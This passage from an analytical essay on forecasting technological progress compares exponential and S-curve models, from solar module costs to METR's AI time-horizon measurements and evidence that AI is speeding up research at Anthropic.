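Because shocks add up, forecasts become more uncertain with each additional year ahead. In a test of 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead, the errors grew with distance much as expected from the model. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, as expected if some of the curves were starting to bend, though there were far fewer long forecasts to check.

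Their choice of data favours steady progress. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of the period could not have known which ones to drop. For several decades, American experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were about three times too low.

They also published a forecast for solar modules, which cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. At their trend of 10% a year, the price should have fallen to about 27 cents by 2024, and their method gives a 95% range from about 6 cents to $1.24. By 2024 modules sold for about 10 cents, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 money. That is within the range, but the range was so wide that only a dramatic change could have put the price outside it. Switching to Wright's law would probably not have fixed a bad forecast, because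 *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one of the two rules misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction by a similar amount.

### S-curves against exponentials

Sood, James and colleagues (2012) made a direct comparison in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They collected records of performance, such as printer resolution and the energy density of car batteries, for 25 technologies in six markets. They then forecast the last five years of each record from the earlier years. Their own model, Step and Wait, assumes that a technology improves in jumps with pauses between them.

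They tested most models twice, once with only the performance record and once with additional information, such as a technology's age and the number of competing technologies. The table shows the error for the median technology on a logarithmic scale, where 0.27 means that a forecast was off by a factor of about 1.3:

| Model | Performance record only | With additional information |
|---|---:|---:|
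| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| No further change | 0.24 | – |
| Step and Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

When forecasts used only the performance record, the logistic clearly beat the exponential, but assuming that performance would stay at its last level did slightly better than either. The logistic may therefore have done well mainly because it flattens, which helps whenever a technology is between jumps. The logistic and the exponential were practically tied when forecasts used more information.

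The result is consistent with both Modis's and Kurzweil's views, because each technology in the sample is a single technical approach, such as inkjet printing or the cathode-ray tube, and both men expect any single approach to reach a limit. Testing Kurzweil's claim would require tracking performance across a whole market as one approach replaces another. Five years is also too short to show whether a trend is nearing its final limit.

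Tsai and colleagues describe other tests of S-curves against different methods. For the efficiency of organic light-emitting diodes, a technique designed for very short data series beat both a Gompertz curve and the Bass model, a common S-curve for the spread of products. For the heights of concrete skyscrapers and the performance of passenger aircraft, a model that linked each technology to its components beat both the logistic and Moore's law. Researchers often test a model they proposed themselves and find that it wins, as Sood and colleagues did, so some of these results may not hold up. Still, the logistic has not beaten other models consistently enough to count as a law.

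### Adoption and performance

Over a long enough period, the logistic is bound to do better on adoption than on performance, since no more than 100% of people can use the internet, whereas processor performance has no such obvious maximum. An exponential curve for the share of households with a telephone eventually passes 100%, which a logistic curve with a sensible ceiling never does.

That advantage is limited, because 100% is only an upper bound. Modis's ceiling of 72% for American internet users was within that bound, but the true figure was more than 90%. Coal's share of world energy also stayed between 0 and 100% but did not follow its curve. Even a forecaster who knew the curve's shape and maximum could have been wrong about dates by decades. According to Communications of the ACM, total adoptions of most technologies follow an S-curve, but the landline telephone took 60 years to reach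 80% adoption, electric power 33 and colour television 15.

Costs and performance have limits too, but they are harder to locate. A solar module can never cost less than its materials, for example, though engineers keep finding ways to use less of them. The tests by Nagy and colleagues and by Farmer and Lafond give good reason to expect recent cost trends to continue for several years, but weaker reason to expect them to last twenty.

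Wright's law suggests one way slowing adoption could slow progress. If total production has been growing by 30% a year, the latest year accounts for about 23% of everything ever made. If the market is now full and annual production stays at that level, the next doubling of total production takes 4.3 years instead of 2.6, the one after that takes 8.7, and the third takes 17. Under Wright's law each doubling still cuts the cost by 24%, so the cost keeps falling, but more and more slowly. A forecaster who expects a technology to get cheaper at its usual pace should therefore check whether its sales are still growing.

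## The dispute over whether AI progress is an S-curve

Most AI forecasters want to know what future systems will be able to do, and sales and prices are a poor guide to that. METR's time horizons are the most closely watched record of what AI systems can do, and people on both sides of the S-curve dispute use them as evidence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the average time taken by the professionals who complete it. The current set has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29% of these tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

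Systems fail more often on longer tasks. For each one, METR fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

In a note on its modelling choices, METR gives a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. The same system succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, so the predicted chance of success drops slowly, from 50% on a 12-hour task to 40% on a 24-hour task. This makes it hard to locate the length at which the system crosses 50%.

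The formula is a logistic curve, but it runs across tasks of different lengths and not across time, so it doesn't build a slowdown into the trend. To get the trend, METR plots the horizons against release dates. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it recalculated the doubling time from several starting years:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
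|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The first row uses old scores for systems from before 2023, which METR did not test again.)

By Yule's test, a quantity whose percentage growth is rising cannot be on a single logistic curve. The new tasks explain some of the speed-up, but it also appears on the old ones, so it is evidence about the growth law as well as the measure. Still, a newer, steeper S-curve could have begun around 2024 and could soon level off.

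### The curve that had already bent

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues published in February 2026 has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so its ceiling is twice its height on that date. METR had scored OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, at 109. A curve with its midpoint between those scores levels off at roughly 200 minutes.

On their data and measure of error, this curve was off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes and METR did not. A curve like theirs gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, whereas METR measured about five minutes, an error that is trivial in minutes but more than tenfold as a ratio. The S-curve fits the recent systems well but the early growth badly.

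Later scores soon passed the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last system in the paper's data and scored 289 minutes on the old tasks. METR added it to the chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. The score's margin of error ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this score alone could not refute the curve.

Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the simple S-curve. A METR researcher, writing in Planned Obsolescence, gives its 95% range as 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate comes from the new tasks, which had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, more than for any other recent system. Raising the curve's 200-minute ceiling by 55% as well puts it at about 5.2 hours, so METR's entire range for Opus 4.6 in February was already above the ceiling.

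People extending the exponential were also too cautious. In January, the same METR researcher made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to between six and seven by the time Opus 4.6 appeared. Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100.

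### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, which separates a system's base ability, B, from the ability it gains by learning to reason step by step, R:

time horizon = g × B × (1 + k × R)

Here g and k are constants, B and R each follow an S-curve, and R applies only to systems trained to reason. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026.

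When quantities are multiplied together, their percentage growth rates add, so a new technology can keep the product growing quickly while an older one slows. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves starts out exponential, grows by a smaller and smaller percentage as each technology matures, and levels off after the last inflection point. In their view, extending METR's exponential assumes further breakthroughs as large as reasoning. Kurzweil had accepted much the same condition for his own forecasts.

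Neither Opus score confirms or rules out this second model, because its forecast stays close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026 and METR's last published measurement dates from May. However, the model fit the existing data less well than the simple S-curve did, and its typical error was about 14 minutes.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also separated reasoning systems from other systems, but fitted straight lines instead of S-curves. It found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Separate trends for the two kinds of system fit best overall, with reasoning systems improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Both groups trace the recent gains to reasoning, but they disagree about whether those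 gains are about to run out, which no one can tell from the shape of a fitted curve.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, without offering a rigorous forecast of their own. The failure of their simple curve supports part of that point, since two reasonable fits to the same 15 systems gave completely different forecasts. But they also concluded that growth was levelling off or possibly linear. The later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which a reader could fairly treat as a claim about the world and check.

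### How long should a mysterious trend last?

Scott Alexander checked the February curve in May 2026, in his Astral Codex Ten post on misidentified S-curves. He listed it first, ahead of the projections for solar power and birth rates. He agrees that AI progress will level off one day, but objects when people use this to imply that it will do so before AI becomes dangerous.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when the trend will end is to understand what drives it. Forecasters know what data centres cost, for example, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. He recommends that someone who knows nothing about these drivers expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. That rule failed to predict when the airspeed record would stop rising.

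The reasoning behind the rule assumes that we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. There is then an even chance that we are in the second half, with less time left than has already passed. More generally, a trend that is T years old ends within the next t years only if more than T/(T + t) of its life is already over. The chance of that is

1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, rising to 50% within seven years.

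He describes seven more years as what we should expect "on average", but seven is the median. The average under this rule is infinite, because the trend has a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years, a 1% chance of lasting another 693, and so on without limit. Yet 63 more years of doubling every seven months would multiply time horizons by more than 10^30. Hardly anyone would give that a 10% chance, so even a forecaster who feels ignorant knows enough to reject part of the rule.

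The answer also depends on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's first reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.2 years | 38% |
| Start of METR's series, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition breakthrough, 2012 | 13.6 years | 13% |

Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. By his wording, the trend's age should be measured from its last change in shape, which METR's doubling times suggest was around 2024. Under the rule, a two-year-old trend has an even chance of changing again within two years. But the rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, which could be another speed-up.

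So the rule is mainly useful as a check on overconfidence. A sceptic who is sure that AI will stall within two years needs evidence about AI, and so does an enthusiast who treats a 22% chance of an early end as negligible.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

Some findings about METR's chart concern only how it measures AI progress. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI systems. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their horizon estimates differ most from METR's for systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, several of them from the GPT-4 era.

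This didn't undermine the exponential trend, though it could have. They also estimated each system's underlying ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons.

As with chess ratings, the growth law depends on the unit, because a steady climb on the ability scale is exponential growth in minutes of human work. Whether there is an inflection point also depends on the unit. A logistic curve in minutes has one halfway up, but the logarithm of that curve has none, because it rises more and more slowly from the start. So "progress was fastest in June 2025" describes progress measured in minutes. A complete halt, however, would show up in any unit.

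METR's own note describes a more urgent problem. The best systems now solve most of the tasks. No task takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take at least eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. Because few tasks remain that it usually fails, the estimate of its time horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve.

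The effects can be perverse. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% further to the right. METR lists other choices that would change the result:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure (done in March 2026) | Up to 20% lower for recent systems |
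| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading systems, very uncertain |
| Drawing a different set of tasks | Often up to twice as high or half as high |

Errors of this size hardly affect the trend since 2019, over which horizons grew from seconds to hours, but they matter a great deal when looking for a recent change in the growth rate. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, horizons had been doubling every two months, which looks like a dramatic acceleration. If it was 7 hours and 11 minutes, METR's estimate from private tasks alone, the doubling time was about five months, which looks like ordinary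 growth.

Scores on a test with a maximum flatten as systems approach 100%, producing an S-curve even if ability keeps rising. METR's time horizons have no maximum, but they become very uncertain as systems approach the limit of its hardest tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart stops there because METR ran short of hard tasks, so the cutoff is not evidence about whether AI progress slowed.

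Adding longer tasks may not solve this. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length at the same rate. The METR researcher at Planned Obsolescence suggests that it might not, because people can split most year-long projects into smaller pieces but can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among ten colleagues. If AI systems learn to manage such projects, a system that handles 80-hour tasks might soon handle much longer ones. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability.

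### Counting AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, avoided task lengths by counting notable AI systems. They fitted the running total from 1950 to 2023 with a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research:

| Wave | Fastest growth | Systems at the ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 |

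One study forecasts that the third wave of AI will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts a fourth. A count of AI papers gave similar dates. The study concludes that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Their chart counts notable AI systems, so it is only weak evidence of how capable AI will become. A year with 50 new systems adds half as much as a year with 100, even if the 50 are far better. Fitting an S-curve to a running total also builds in an eventual decline in the yearly number, as it did when Modis fitted one to Microsoft's total revenue. Their curve implies that the yearly number will fall from about 96 in 2024 to about 10 in 2040. If the industry kept releasing 96 notable systems a year, the forecast would be wrong even though the pace had not increased.

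The three logistics fit the data very well, explaining 99.96% of the variation, against 94.5% for an exponential. But they also tried a formula that researchers use for financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, and it explained 99.95%. On a score that penalises extra constants, where lower is better, the two were practically tied, at 168.6 for the logistics and 168.9 for the bubble formula. The logistics had smaller percentage errors, but a curve that levels off and one that accelerates towards a critical date still described the same history almost equally well. The data also end just before the supposed peak of the third wave, so the downward half of that wave is entirely a forecast.

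### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If better AI sped up research, that would be direct evidence about the growth law, because the explosive cases of the research equation depend on this feedback. METR looked for it at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining internal records, including scores for unreleased systems.

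They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

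METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80% of it, to AI's help with research. On that estimate, AI's help alone had raised the pace by about 80% over the old one. METR also heard that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few contributions fully autonomously.

The speed-up is easier to establish than its cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the index put the new rate at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. Including all developers' models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The 80% figure is also very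 uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave these answers little weight because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

Indirect evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't establish the size of the effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree.

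Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but says the details could help others go faster. The removed material could make the case look stronger or weaker to readers, who for now have to rely on METR's judgement.

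Even with these limits, the assessment is evidence against an inflection point in 2024 or June 2025, at least for this company and this index. It doesn't show that growth will become explosive. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to add more to research than the next one requires. A test of this would need several successive measurements of the pace, but METR has compared only two periods.

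The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year away from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. METR gives him some support, since it saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it says it is not confident in the result. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept that invention is speeding up inside AI companies and still expect slow diffusion outside them.

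Progress could also slow because people decide to slow it. While METR was working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Modis would see this as society starting to restrain a runaway trend. If the companies do slow down, time horizons may follow an S-curve for a reason that nobody could have found by fitting curves to earlier scores.
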